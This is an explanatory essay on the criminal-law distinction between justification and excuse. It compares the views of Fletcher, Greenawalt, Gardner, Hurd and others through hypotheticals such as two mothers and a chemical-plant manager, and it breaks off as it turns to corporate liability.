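# Justification and excuse when organizations do wrong

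## What justification and excuse mean in criminal law

Criminal law has two reasons for acquitting a person who did what a statute forbids: justification and excuse. A defendant who pleads justification claims that the act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances, while one who pleads excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies being to blame for it. Milhizer (2004), in *Justification and Excuse*, illustrates the difference with two mothers. The first breaks into a hardware store and takes tools she needs to free her son from a house fire. The second robs the store because a kidnapper is holding her son and will return him only if she does. Hardly anyone would want to punish either mother. But the first did what a bystander would have hoped she would do, while the second wronged a shopkeeper who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, and the case for acquitting her is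 that very few parents could have refused.

People who explain a harmful decision by pointing to outside pressure, or to what their competitors were doing, are usually offering a justification or an excuse, often without making clear which. They need to choose, because the two defences have different conditions and leave other people in different positions afterwards.

### Three questions, asked in order

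In the encyclopedia article *Justification*, the American legal theorist George Fletcher breaks criminal liability into three questions, asked in order. Did the act break a valid rule of the criminal law? If so, was the breach unlawful, rather than justified by the circumstances? If it was unlawful, is this particular person accountable for it? If the answer to any of these is no, the person is not criminally liable.

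Someone who answers "no" to the opening question denies wrongdoing, claiming to have broken no rule and so to need neither a justification nor an excuse. Fletcher's example is killing a fly. The first mother would also have broken no rule if the store's owner had told the neighbours to help themselves in an emergency, because entering with permission is not trespass.

It can be hard to tell a denial of wrongdoing from a justification. Fletcher's test is whether a significant harm remains once the facts are known. A patient's consent to surgery turns what would have been an injury into cooperation, and nobody regrets the cut as a harm. Killing an attacker in self-defence does leave a harm, because the defender had to sacrifice a human life to save her own. Fletcher concedes that some cases are hard to classify, such as consent to a beating, where the answer depends on what a society thinks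 the rule against violence is for. Claims also move between categories over time. English common law used to excuse accidental killing, but lawyers now treat accident as a denial that the killing was intentional or negligent, and therefore that it was a criminal wrong.

An excuse comes up only after the other two answers have failed. Lawyers can plead all three in the alternative, but nobody can coherently believe all three about the same act.

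### Lesser evils and duress

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) has convenient wording for both defences that matter here. The Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, adopted the text in 1962 as a template for legislatures. According to the Institute's director, thirty-four later state codes drew on it in part.

Section 3.02 sets out the lesser-evils defence, which many legal systems call necessity. It justifies breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm. The defendant must have believed her conduct was necessary to avoid a harm or evil to herself or someone else. That harm must be greater than the one the law she broke is meant to prevent. The legislature must also not have settled the matter already, either by writing a specific exception for the situation or by plainly ruling the defence out. The first mother easily meets these conditions. However,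 her belief counts only towards whether her conduct was necessary, and she does not get to decide whether a child's life outweighs a shop's property.

To be justified, a defendant must have acted for the reason she gives. Fletcher imagines a patient who punches a doctor out of anger about the bill, unaware that the doctor was about to kill him by injecting air into his veins. The facts would have justified the punch, but the patient has no justification because he did not act on them.

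Section 3.02 does not require the danger to be imminent. Fletcher thinks this is a mistake, and asks what would stop someone from blowing up the Alaska oil pipeline because they judge that its threat to the environment outweighs the harm of losing it. Restricting the defence to emergencies leaves such judgments to the legislature. The *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes copies the Institute's wording almost exactly but adds the word "imminent". Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states had refused to enact any general defence of this kind, and that the states with one restrict it heavily. So although section 3.02 states the idea clearly, it is a poor guide to what an American court will accept.

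Duress is the defence of having acted under a threat that a person of reasonable firmness could not be expected to resist. Lawyers usually class it as an excuse. Under section 2.09, the threat must be of unlawful force against the defendant or someone else, and it must have coerced the defendant into the crime. A threat to somebody's livelihood or property does not qualify. The standard is partly objective, so the defence fails if a person of reasonable firmness would have resisted in the same situation. The section does not require the crime to have done less harm than the threat would have done.

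English law defines duress more narrowly. A 2006 consultation paper on duress and necessity by Ireland's Law Reform Commission sets out the limits that the House of Lords, then the highest British court, stated in *R v Hasan*. The threat must be of death or serious injury to the defendant, their immediate family or someone close to them. The defendant must have had no reasonable way to evade the threat, and the defence does not extend to murder, attempted murder or some forms of treason.

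Both of the Institute's sections have a rule on prior fault, meaning the defendant's responsibility for creating the situation she relies on as a defence, but the two rules differ. Suppose the first mother started the fire by carelessly leaving a pan on the stove. Under section 3.02, her carelessness removes the defence only for a charge that carelessness is enough to prove, such as negligently injuring a passer-by as she broke the window. She keeps the defence for a charge that requires purpose, as theft normally does. Likewise, recklessness removes the defence only for crimes that a person can commit recklessly.

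Section 2.09 is harsher about recklessness. If the second mother had recklessly got involved with the kidnapper's gang when such threats were probable, she would lose the defence to every charge, including robbery. If she had been merely negligent, she would lose it only for crimes that require no more than negligence. *Hasan* is stricter still, because anyone who voluntarily accepted the risk of such threats loses the defence.

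The second mother might not need the defence of duress. Milhizer concedes in a footnote that her robbery also benefits society on balance, because losing some property is a smaller evil than the death of a child. Section 2.09 expressly leaves that argument open to her. A court could answer that robbery also puts the shopkeeper in fear of violence, but the comparison would probably still favour her. Milhizer's more extreme variation shows the excuse more clearly. A kidnapper threatens to cut off the child's hand unless the mother cuts off a stranger's hand, or even both hands and an arm. Neither injury would be a lesser evil than the one she prevents, so her only possible defence is that the pressure was too much for her.

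### Necessity as an excuse: *Perka v. The Queen*

Some courts accept a plea of necessity without accepting that the defendant did right. The leading Canadian case, decided in 1984, involved a boat carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Perka v. The Queen*, mechanical trouble and dangerous weather drove the smugglers to the Canadian coast, where the boat ran aground and they unloaded the cargo to protect it. Police arrested them for bringing drugs into Canada, but the smugglers said they had never meant to land there.

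The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Latimer* (2001) quotes the court's reasoning at length. Justice Dickson, for the majority, rested the defence on human weakness. He reasoned that a humane legal system cannot demand strict obedience in an emergency when normal instincts, whether of self-preservation or altruism, push overwhelmingly the other way. The act is still wrongful, but the person is excused: "Praise is indeed not bestowed, but pardon is." According to *Necessity as a Justification*, a critique of the decision, both Dickson and Justice Wilson, who wrote a minority opinion, adopted parts of Fletcher's classification.

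Dickson set three conditions: the defendant must face imminent peril, have no reasonable legal alternative, and not inflict harm out of proportion to the harm avoided. In *Latimer* the court tightened the wording of the peril condition to require a danger that is on the verge of happening and virtually certain, not merely foreseeable or likely. Prior fault also matters, because a defendant who clearly should have foreseen and avoided the situation cannot reasonably claim immediate peril. Robert Latimer had killed his severely disabled twelve-year-old daughter, who was in constant pain and facing another operation. The court found that he met none of the conditions. The operation did not threaten her life, better pain relief was available, and he could have gone on caring for her or let an institution do so.

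The court requires the avoided harm to be at least comparable in gravity to the harm done, whereas section 3.02 requires it to be greater. The court's test is more generous to defendants than a lesser-evils test but less generous than Milhizer, who would excuse a mother who takes two hands and an arm to save one hand. Dickson would not excuse a greater harm done to avert a lesser one. Fletcher's companion article, *Excuse*, takes a position in between. It holds that an excuse does not require a formal balancing of harms, but that courts grow more demanding as the gap widens. Perjury to escape a serious beating would probably be excused, but maiming several people to escape minor injuries would not.

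Legal systems also disagree about whether natural dangers can excuse a crime. According to Fletcher, the German code of 1975 covers human threats and natural dangers under a single excuse, which is available even for killing. In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the English judges allowed neither excuse nor justification for starving sailors who had killed and eaten a companion. English courts have since developed a plea called duress of circumstances, which the Law Reform Commission describes as necessity in all but name.

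The first mother would also be acquitted in Canada. The fire is imminent, her response is clearly proportionate and, unless someone was there to lend her the tools, she had no lawful way to get them in time. But on Dickson's reasoning, the court would excuse her while still regarding her act as wrong.

### What turns on the label

The distinction between justification and excuse matters mainly to people other than the defendant. For the defendant the verdict is the same, so many lawyers have thought the difference academic. The Code's drafters doubted that they could draw a sensible line, and thought the added complexity would outweigh the benefit even if they could, according to *Justification versus Excuse*, a section of a criminal-law textbook. The Law Reform Commission calls the distinction unimportant in practice, because in most systems a defendant who makes the wrong choice under severe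 pressure will be excused anyway. Ireland's leading judgment on duress, *Attorney General v Whelan* (1933), uses "justification" and "excuse" for the same plea.

A justification extends to anyone who knows the facts that support it, while an excuse is personal to the individual under pressure. A neighbour who holds the ladder while the first mother climbs into the store has therefore done nothing unlawful, and could lawfully have fetched the tools alone. A friend who drives the second mother to the robbery is an accessory, meaning someone who helps or encourages another person's wrong, and cannot rely on her defence. The friend could seek a separate defence under Section 2.09, which covers threats against other people, but would have to show that a person of reasonable firmness would have given in with somebody else's child at stake. German law confines the excuse to dangers facing the defendant,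 relatives and people close to the defendant, which might exclude the friend. A lesser-evils plea, if the court accepted it, would cover both the second mother and her friend.

Lawyers dispute whether the driver is guilty of anything. If an excuse means that no offence took place, the driver had no offence to assist. Fletcher answers that the offence consists of the unlawful act, which remains unlawful even when the person who did it is excused. The textbook's examples fit this view. A person who supplies a gun for justified self-defence commits no crime, while a sane person who supplies one to a killer acting under an insane delusion can be convicted of murder. Under the Institute's text, a court can convict an accomplice even after acquitting the main actor, if the offence is proved to have taken place. The text also holds a person accountable for causing an "innocent or irresponsible"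 person to commit a crime. That rule fits the kidnapper, who caused the robbery, much better than the driver, who only helped.

Whether an act is justified or merely excused also affects who may resist it. Western legal systems generally allow self-defence only against unlawful force, so an owner who knows about the fire may not wrestle the first mother away from the tool rack. The second mother's robbery remains unlawful, so the shopkeeper or a customer may resist it. The Code limits this resistance, but the limits don't always protect the person who is excused. Someone defending property must normally ask the intruder to stop before using force, and may use deadly force only in a few situations. One of these is a robbery by a person who has threatened deadly force, so a shopkeeper could lawfully shoot a woman whom a jury would have acquitted.

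Fletcher gives the example of a prisoner who escapes to avoid violence from other inmates. The guards must let him go if the escape is justified, but they may stop him if it is only excused. Most people think that guards should stop escapes even from dire conditions, and Fletcher infers from this that the defence must be an excuse. Because his classification depends on that view of what the guards should do, anyone who disagrees about the guards will disagree about the classification too.

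Mistakes cause a further difficulty. Suppose the first mother had mistaken barbecue smoke for a house fire. American law tends to grant justifications based on an honest belief, so the owner would seem to have no right to resist a pointless break-in. Fletcher, writing about mistaken self-defence, prefers the German view that even a reasonable mistake only excuses the act.

The label also affects whether others may do the same thing next time. A justification makes an exception to the prohibition that anyone may use, so the next parent who sees a child in a burning house may break into a locked hardware store to help. An excuse leaves the prohibition unchanged. Acquitting the second mother does not permit other parents to rob shops, or permit her to do it again. If the kidnapper rang a second time, she would have to show again that she could not have resisted, and a court would ask why she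 had not gone to the police in the meantime. The textbook gives the example of a woman deciding whether to kill an abusive partner in his sleep. She needs to know beforehand whether the law regards the act as right, not just whether a jury might forgive her. Milhizer documents many courts and legislatures that conflate the two defences, which leaves her without an answer. Georgia once abolished the difference between excusable and justifiable homicide by statute, on the ground that no rational distinction existed.

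The remainder is what a defendant still owes after a successful defence, such as an explanation, an apology or compensation. Under section 3.01 of the Institute's text, a justification does not abolish or impair any remedy available in a civil action, so the first mother may have to pay for the lock and the tools if the civil law of her state gives the owner a claim. Section 2.09 does not bar civil claims either. What the two mothers owe differs more in kind than in amount. The first owes the owner an explanation and perhaps the cost of the damage, but it would be odd to demand that she repent. The second also owes an apology, because she wronged the shopkeeper and admits it in making her defence.

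At common law, a man who killed in a brawl because he had no other way to survive escaped execution but forfeited his property, while a statute of 1532 spared both the life and the property of someone who killed an aggressor. Forfeiture no longer applies. Section 3.01 only preserves remedies that exist elsewhere, so what the owner can recover depends on the jurisdiction.

### Rules for the public and rules for judges

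An excuse leaves the prohibition in place, but people may know about the excuse and act on that knowledge. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, gives the best-known account of this problem. He starts from Jeremy Bentham's observation that "let no man steal" and an instruction to the judge to hang convicted thieves are two separate laws addressed to different people. Dan-Cohen calls the first kind conduct rules, which guide the public, and the second decision rules, which guide officials. He rejects Bentham's assumption that the instruction to the judge always implies a matching instruction to the public. He argues that whether the two should match is a question of policy, and that sometimes they should not.

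To show when, he imagines a society divided between two soundproof rooms, one for the public and one for officials, so that lawmakers can send each a separate message. He then asks which room should be told about the defence of duress. Lawyers had disagreed about duress for centuries. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge, wanted the law to forbid crime most emphatically when the temptation is strongest. Others thought it unfair to punish people for yielding to pressure that the judge would have yielded to as well. The soundproof rooms satisfy both sides, because the public hears only that robbery is a crime, while judges hear that they should not punish someone who robbed under a threat they could not have resisted themselves.

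In practice, the public can learn about rules meant for judges. Such a rule then has what Dan-Cohen calls a conduct side effect, because it weakens the prohibition for anyone who knows about it. He thinks the separation between what officials hear and what the public hears is always partial, and that legal systems can be read as exploiting it by sending some messages in forms more likely to reach officials than the public. He offers this as an interpretation that evidence cannot prove, and he does not endorse the practice. His division between rules for the public and rules for officials does not exactly match the one between justification and excuse, since he analyses necessity as a possible rule for judges alone. Fletcher, by contrast, places every justification among the rules for the public and every excuse among the rules for officials.

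Fletcher also argues that someone who breaks the law expecting to be excused has given a good reason to refuse the excuse, because the excuse depends on the act having been in some sense involuntary. Stated that broadly, the argument seems too strong, because a person can know about an excuse without relying on it. A criminal lawyer whose child is kidnapped knows the rules on duress well but may be as helpless as any other parent.

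The argument is much stronger when the expected acquittal was part of the reason for acting. Suppose a driver takes well-paid work in a district where gangs force drivers at gunpoint to carry drugs, partly because he has worked out that no court will blame him for complying. When a gang threatens him, he is really in danger and really afraid. But he has treated the excuse as a permission and the threat as a condition of the job. Permission requires a justification, so he would have to show that carrying the drugs prevented a greater harm than it caused, and that he was not to blame for having to choose. Section 2.09 would probably deny him a duress defense anyway, because he recklessly put himself in a situation where the threat was probable.

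## How Fletcher, Greenawalt and Gardner draw the line

People who agree that a justification concerns the act and an excuse concerns the person can still disagree about which cases belong to each. They disagree most about someone who acts on a well-supported belief that turns out to be false.

Suppose safety regulations make it an offence to restart a chemical plant's cooling line without a two-hour pressure test. One night two gauges show a storage tank heating fast enough to explode within the hour, so the manager restarts the line without the test to cool the tank. She has good reason to trust the gauges, because a contractor serviced them last month and they agree with each other. But they share a faulty power supply, and the tank was never hot. The untested line bursts and burns a technician. If she had been right about the tank, the lesser-evils defence would probably have covered her.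 Was she justified anyway, or only excused?

### Fletcher: the deed and the person

Fletcher took his three questions from German criminal law, where courts ask in turn whether the act meets the definition of the offence, whether it was wrongful, and whether the wrong can be held against the person who did it (attribution).

The definition has to describe something that a person should have to answer for. In *Fletcher on Offences and Defences*, the Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner (2004) quotes Fletcher's test that the definition must contain enough to state "a coherent moral imperative". Carrying an object is not incriminating. It looks worse if the object belongs to someone else, and worse again if the owner did not agree, and by then there is something to justify. Restarting an untested line at a chemical plant easily passes this test.

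At the second stage, wrongdoing, the patient who punched his doctor had no justification because he did not know the facts that supported one. The manager, by contrast, responded to what she thought was a danger, but there was none, so on Fletcher's view she did wrong and needs an excuse.

Fletcher's best-known argument for separating wrongdoing from blame concerns a psychotic aggressor. Two people are in a lift when one of them, in a psychotic state, attacks the other with a knife. The victim can survive only by killing him. No court would convict the attacker, because he is insane. But if his insanity made the attack lawful, the victim would have no right of self-defence. Weighing the harms does not justify killing him either, because there is one innocent life on each side. Fletcher concludes that insanity excuses the attacker but leaves the attack unlawful, so the victim may resist and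 a bystander may help her.

This fits his more general incompatibility thesis, which Hurd (1999) quotes in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability*: the two sides in a conflict cannot both be justified. At the chemical plant, an engineer who knows the gauges are faulty may therefore keep the manager away from the controls. The manager is blameless but has no right to restart the line.

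Attribution is the hardest stage to explain. In *Rethinking Criminal Law Excuses*, a 1980 review of Fletcher's main book, Fingarette supports treating it separately. English-speaking courts had tended to treat an excuse as a denial that the defendant had the knowledge or intention the crime requires. But insane offenders often know exactly what they are doing, and some plan their crimes for a long time. Courts that wanted to acquit them had to pretend that they did not "really" know. It is more honest to admit that such a person intentionally broke the law and then ask whether they deserve punishment.

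Fletcher uses character to explain why some people who intentionally break the law should escape punishment. He thinks punishment should match what offenders deserve, which depends on what kind of people they are. A court may not examine a defendant's whole life, so it has to infer character from the crime. An excuse blocks that inference. For example, a witness who lies in court to escape a savage beating has not shown that she is a dishonest person.

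Fletcher describes an excused act as reflecting a limited, temporary distortion of the person's character. Fingarette finds this description hard to apply. Someone who has been insane throughout adult life has no other character for the insanity to distort, yet insanity is Fletcher's model of an excuse. And a decent person who gives in to a sudden temptation has acted out of character but is not excused.

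Fletcher offers a second explanation, that excused acts are "morally involuntary" because the pressure left too little room for choice. He treats how much choice is enough as a matter of moral judgment. Fingarette objects that this reasoning is circular, because involuntariness was supposed to explain why we should not blame the person, but we have to decide whether to blame the person before we can call the act involuntary.

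The manager fits neither explanation well. Nobody forced her, and her character was sound, since she did what a careful manager would do with those readings. Fletcher concedes that it is strained to call mistakes involuntary and discusses them separately, but Fingarette could find no reason in that discussion why mistakes should excuse. We certainly cannot infer a bad character from what she did, but that is because her mistake was reasonable, and Fletcher's theory does not explain what is special about reasonable mistakes. His view that she did wrong without being to blame is more convincing than his account of why.

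### Greenawalt: warranted acts

Kent Greenawalt, who taught law at Columbia University, would have called the manager justified. In *The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse* (1984), he argued that American law should stop trying to separate the two defences systematically. Hurd, a former student of his, sets out the argument in detail before attacking it.

Greenawalt did accept a rough difference between justification and excuse. A justified act is "warranted", while an excused act is unwarranted but the person is not to blame for it. Whether an act is warranted depends on the reasons the person had at the time. For example, a firefighter might burn down a row of houses to stop a forest fire from reaching a town. If the forest fire then dies out on its own, burning the houses turns out to have been unnecessary, but Greenawalt would still say that the firefighter was justified.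 This fits ordinary usage, since most people would think it odd, even insulting, to tell the firefighter that she had done wrong but could be forgiven.

Reasonable mistakes also cause trouble for other theorists' tests. Fletcher's test is whether anyone may lawfully resist the act. Greenawalt imagines a woman who reasonably believes that the man circling her house has come to kill her. She shoots at him, but he is only there to read the meter. Greenawalt thinks she is justified in shooting and he is justified in shooting back. He thinks such conflicts can also arise without a mistake. Suppose John attacks Mike with a knife and Mike justifiably draws his own. Arnold, a much stronger man who could disarm them both, would be justified in doing so even though he would be stopping Mike from defending himself.

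Under a different test, an act is justified only if nobody has a right that it not be done. Greenawalt's counterexample is Megan, who is innocent of a murder despite powerful evidence against her. She has a right not to be arrested, but an officer with a warrant is justified in arresting her, and she may not fight him off.

Some theorists say instead that justifications depend on the situation and excuses on the individual, but justifications also depend on what the individual believes. If Sue shoots David without realizing that he has begun to draw a gun on her, she cannot claim self-defence. Excuses also contain general standards, such as the "person of reasonable firmness" in the law of duress. Greenawalt concluded that no single test sorts all the cases the way people ordinarily would.

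Greenawalt also had doubts about the moral judgments on which the distinction depends. It is unclear whether acts that are permissible but less than ideal need an excuse. People also disagree about whether someone may save her own life at the expense of an innocent stranger's. A code that classified every defence as either a justification or an excuse would have to settle such questions or, he feared, hide the disagreement behind a label.

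Juries add another difficulty, because in criminal trials they normally return a general verdict of guilty or not guilty without reasons. Half the jurors in the manager's trial might think she did the right thing, while the other half might think she did wrong but feel that they would have done the same. They could all vote to acquit, and nobody would learn why. To find out, a court would have to make the jurors agree on a theory as well as a verdict. Greenawalt thought a rigorous distinction between justification and excuse would probably complicate jurors' work, and preferred to group similar situations so that they could concentrate on what mattered to guilt.

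Hurd replies that his definition cannot stand on its own. To believe that an act is justified, a person must have some idea of what would justify it, and that idea can't just be "my believing that it is". Evidence also has to be evidence of something, so we can ask whether the woman reasonably believed she was entitled to shoot only if we already know when shooting is right, regardless of what she believes.

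This is correct, but it weakens Greenawalt's position less than she suggests. He could say that shooting is right when it is necessary to stop a killer, and warranted when there is good evidence that it is necessary. These are two different standards, and there is nothing circular about holding both. The remaining question is which of them should be called "justified".

Hurd thinks the law should call an act "justified" only if it is actually right. She separates wrongdoing from culpability, which is roughly whether the person intended to do wrong or should have seen that she would. The woman who shoots the meter reader does wrong without being culpable, and Hurd thinks the law should create a special excuse for her. Sue's shooting of David was right because it saved her life, but she was culpable because she meant to murder him. Hurd would call the shooting justified and convict Sue of attempted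 murder.

Hurd's approach lets her keep the traditional tests, with one exception she acknowledges. In Fletcher's prison example, the guard's role may require him to stop every escape, even a justified one. The guard and the prisoner would then both be acting rightly, and the test of whether others may interfere would not work. She leaves this open in the article. Many people in organizations have roles like the guard's. A safety inspector might be right to stop every untested restart, including one by a manager whose tank really was about to explode.

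### Gardner: reasons, remainders and roles

Gardner, in *Justifications and Reasons* (1996), agrees with Fletcher about the manager but gives a better explanation. He distinguishes the reasons that apply to people from the reasons they act on. An act is justified only if there really is a reason for it that the reasons against it do not defeat, and the person acts for that reason. The manager acted in the belief that the tank was overheating, but it wasn't. *In Defence of Defences* (Gardner 2002) gives the example of somebody who strays without warning onto the set of an action film and fights off an actor. He has every reason to believe that he must defend himself, although he has no actual reason to do so.

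This is an excuse, rather than simply a failed justification, because the manager's belief was itself justified. She had good reasons for it and held it because of them. Gardner explains duress similarly, as unjustified action out of justified fear. His account fills the gap that Fingarette found in Fletcher, because it treats reasonable mistakes as the basic case of an excuse instead of an awkward exception.

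The requirement to act for the right reason goes back to *R v Dadson* (1850). Dadson, a constable, shot an escaping thief in the leg. He would have been entitled to fire on a felon, and the thief's earlier convictions made him one, but Dadson did not know about them and the court upheld Dadson's conviction. Gardner contrasts this with *R v Deller* (1952), in which a man selling a car said something about it that he believed was false. It turned out to be true, so there had been no false pretence and he was not guilty. Dadson needed a justifying reason because he had shot a man, but Deller had broken no rule, so his motives did not matter.

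The importance of motive is not obvious when someone has done the right thing. Hurd quotes a casebook question about whether it was still good that the aggressor was stopped. Gardner answers that reasons can guide people only by motivating them, so those who act for sound reasons are more likely to do what they should. On his view, people who do right for bad reasons have been lucky. He requires only one sound reason, which need not be noble.

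According to Gardner, harmful side effects count against an act, but benefits count in its favour only if the person acted for the sake of them. This limits how anyone can defend a decision afterwards. For example, a company that drops a pressure test to save money cannot later justify this by pointing out that the early restart happened to prevent an explosion.

Not every sound reason justifies breaking a rule, either. Gardner borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that a rule is both a reason to do something and a reason to ignore some of the considerations against doing it. A person who has made a promise, for example, should not break it just because that would be cheap and convenient. A criminal prohibition excludes every reason for breaking it, however weighty, and a justificatory defence lets particular reasons back in. Whoever wrote the plant's safety rules presumably knew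 that a two-hour test would mean two hours of lost production. The manager therefore cannot plead lost production, but the lesser-evils defence allows her to plead danger to life.

Gardner also holds that a justified wrong is still a wrong. He rejects what he calls the closure view, which he finds in both Kant and the utilitarians. On that view, we add up everything for and against an act before deciding whether it was wrong, so a justified act isn't wrong at all. Gardner answers that the reasons against an act can still apply even when they are defeated. He cites the legal scholar Kenneth Campbell's example of someone who kills a terrorist about to detonate a bomb in a crowd. The killing is clearly permissible, but if the terrorist's life had any value, something bad has happened, and it would have been better if nobody had needed to kill him.

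These surviving reasons explain the remainder. According to Gardner, people who commit a fully justified wrong often have a duty to show regret, apologize or make reparation, and they always have a duty to offer their justification. If the tank really had been overheating, the manager would still owe the burned technician an explanation, and probably more. Gardner therefore expects more of justified people than do those who think only excused people should apologize. He admits that he does not fully argue for this view in the article, but it matches how people behave. A doctor who misses her daughter's wedding to save a patient apologizes without meaning that she should have let the patient die.

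Gardner begins his account of excuses in *The Gist of Excuses* by rejecting the idea that an excuse stops us from inferring a person's character from the deed. He has other writers in mind, but the objection applies to Fletcher as well. Cowards are people who tend to do cowardly things, so even a single cowardly act is the beginning of cowardice and reflects on the person. Someone offering an excuse therefore can't concede that the act was cowardly and then deny that it reflects on them. They have to show that the act, although wrong, was not cowardly. More generally, they have to show that they acted with as much courage, care or restraint as we were entitled to expect.

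How much we are entitled to expect of a person depends on their role. Gardner imagines a young soldier at a checkpoint who has heard that terrorists may attack that day. A motorist reaches for her documents, and the soldier, thinking she is going for a gun, panics and shoots her. Gardner asks whether he was as level-headed as a soldier of his rank and training should be, whereas some theorists would ask whether he was as level-headed as he was capable of being. Staying calm under threat is a large part of a soldier's job, so a soldier who can't do it is open to criticism as unfit for the job.

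Gardner notes that the same approach applies to technical skill. An amateur first-aider may be excused for a clumsy diagnosis when a doctor would not be. The law itself sets some of these standards, and Gardner lists the honesty required of company directors among them.

So the manager may not have an excuse. A night porter left alone with those gauges might be excused for believing them. A plant manager might be expected to know that two gauges on one power supply can fail together, and to spend thirty seconds checking a third instrument. If so, her belief was unreasonable for someone in her position, and she has no excuse.

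This may seem harsh on people who cannot meet the standard. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that excuses should protect people who lacked the capacity to obey. Gardner replies that people need to be able to follow the definitions of crimes, but that excuses are not meant to guide anyone. His reply deals with guidance but not so well with fairness. For example, if a company promotes someone far beyond her abilities, she may well think that whoever promoted her shares the blame.

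Gardner thinks that a responsible person would rather be justified than excused, even when either defence would lead to an acquittal. It is best to have done no wrong, next best to have a justification, then an excuse, and worst to have to deny responsibility for one's actions. A justification shows that the person reasoned correctly, while an excuse shows that she reasoned competently but got something wrong.

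Someone who denies responsibility gives up on explaining themselves as a reasoning person. Gardner illustrates this with women who killed violent partners and had to choose between two partial defences in English law at the time. Provocation allowed a woman to say that her reaction made sense given what her partner had done to her. Diminished responsibility required her to say that something was wrong with her mind. Both reduced murder to manslaughter, but Gardner thinks any self-respecting defendant would prefer provocation.

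Gardner would also not call the psychotic attacker in the lift excused, because the attacker is not responsible and so needs no excuse. The victim may still resist, because Gardner, like Fletcher, considers the attack unjustified.

This kind of self-respect also gives people a motive to claim too much. The manager would rather say "I was right to restart the line" than "anyone in my position would have believed those gauges", even if only the second is true.

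### Where the verdicts part

Small changes to the facts show what each theorist is committed to. The table assumes that nothing else is wrong with her defence.

| What happened | Fletcher | Greenawalt | Gardner | Hurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank is cool, but the manager reasonably believes it is overheating | Excused | Justified | Excused, if she met the standard for a plant manager | Excused |
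| The tank is overheating, and she restarts the line to cool it | Justified | Justified | Justified, but with a remainder | Justified |
| The tank is overheating, but she does not know this and skips the test to save money | No defence | No defence | No defence | Justified, but liable for an attempt |

In the original case, where the tank is cool, the theorists use different labels but agree on two outcomes. They would all acquit the manager if she met Gardner's standard. They would also all let the engineer who knows about the faulty gauges stop her, although Greenawalt would add that both are justified.

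Greenawalt's view is more useful for advising the next manager. She will know what the gauges show but not whether the tank is really hot, so any useful advice has to be about evidence. Telling her to restart the line only when the danger is real would not help.

The technician has more reason to prefer Fletcher and Gardner's view. He was burned in an accident that prevented nothing, and they can say that the manager wronged him, while Greenawalt's label suggests that she has nothing to apologize for. Their view also separates whether the danger was real from whether it was reasonable to believe in it, and outsiders can investigate each question on its own. An organization that calls its decision justified should have to answer both questions.

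### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Some critics think theorists expect too much from the distinction between justification and excuse. Berman (2003) argues in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality* that the distinction, as a way of classifying legal defences, has nothing to do with whether an act was morally wrong. On this view, a justified act is not a crime, while an excused defendant has committed a crime but is not punishable. Whether a justification should depend on the defendant's beliefs is then a question of policy, which analysing the word "justification" cannot settle. A legislature could put the manager in either category for its own reasons.

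Berman's argument is persuasive about statutes, and it explains why American codes can treat mistaken self-defenders as justified without contradiction. But it doesn't affect most of Gardner's theory, because Gardner says he is interested in justification as people ordinarily understand it, not in the word's legal meaning. Berman does show that calling conduct legally justified proves little outside court. A company with a statutory justification has established that its conduct was not criminal, but it would need a further argument to show that the conduct was right.

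Chin (2009), in *Unjustified*, goes further and argues that the distinction is of no practical use to the criminal justice system. He points out that an acquittal means only that the prosecution did not prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the distinction's defenders say that acquittals could send clear moral messages. A jury that thinks a claim of self-defence is probably false may still have to acquit, and the verdict would then not reflect well on the defendant. To produce reliable moral messages, trials would need new procedures for finding out what happened, and as far as Chin knows, nobody has explained how those would work.

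He also denies that all justifications, or all excuses, should share the same procedural rules, because the defences within each group differ too much. He thinks the distinction does little to settle who is guilty as an accessory, since under modern codes a helper's guilt depends on his own conduct and state of mind. Suppose a worker opens a valve for the manager. The worker should not be condemned if he believed gauges that turned out to be wrong, but if he knew they were faulty and kept quiet, the manager's innocence should not protect him.

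Chin is right that the helper's beliefs settle many of these cases, but they do not settle all of them. The friend who drove the second mother to the hardware store knew every relevant fact, yet we cannot say whether she helped with something right or wrong until we decide whether the robbery was right. Chin's argument about verdicts is stronger, but it applies only to courts. Executives who explain a decision to the public, or to the people it hurt, do not have to give a one-word answer. They can say whether they think the decision was right, and others can hold them to it.

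Another worry is that justification and excuse might be the same defence. *Excuse, justification and collapse* (2024) begins with a witness who commits perjury because a mobster has threatened to slash her face. Normally we would say that she did wrong but had an excuse, since many of us would have given in too. But if we sympathize enough to acquit her, we could instead say that lying in court is permissible for people facing a credible threat that many could not resist. Any excuse could seemingly be rewritten as a very narrow permission, and we would then need only one kind of defence.

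The worry is most pressing for theories like Gardner's, which judge an excuse by what we can expect of people. If someone did all that we could expect, she may seem to have done nothing wrong. The article concedes that in morality we probably can't rule this out without first taking a position on what makes acts wrong. Its solution is limited to criminal law and depends on the difference between a legislature and an individual. Legislators can give weight to institutional considerations when they decide what to forbid, but it may be unfair to expect a frightened person to give those considerations the same weight.

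In the chemical plant example, legislators could permit managers to skip the safety test whenever reliable gauges show an emergency. But they have to consider every plant, including those where the gauges are old or where managers would welcome a reason to save two hours. They might sensibly keep restarts without the test unlawful unless the emergency is real. The manager had one tank to deal with and less than an hour to act, and a court should not expect her to have considered how other plants would use the same permission. The court can therefore excuse her without changing the rule.

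Outside the law, no legislature separates justification from excuse. Anyone who says the manager was excused rather than justified has to explain what was wrong with restarting the line. Gardner would say it was wrong because the tank was not hot.

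## Applying the two defences to a company and to its executives

Suppose nobody senior is on site when the gauges at a chemical plant show a tank overheating. A night operator telephones the company's operations director, who orders him to restart the cooling line without a pressure test. The operator opens the valve, and the line bursts and burns a technician. Prosecutors could charge the company, the director who made the decision and the operator who carried it out.

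The operator, the director and the company may have different defences. The operator may have trusted an order from someone who knew more than he did. The director may have cared mainly about two hours of lost production. The company may have had a report about the gauges' faulty power supply in its files for months.

### How a wrong becomes the company's

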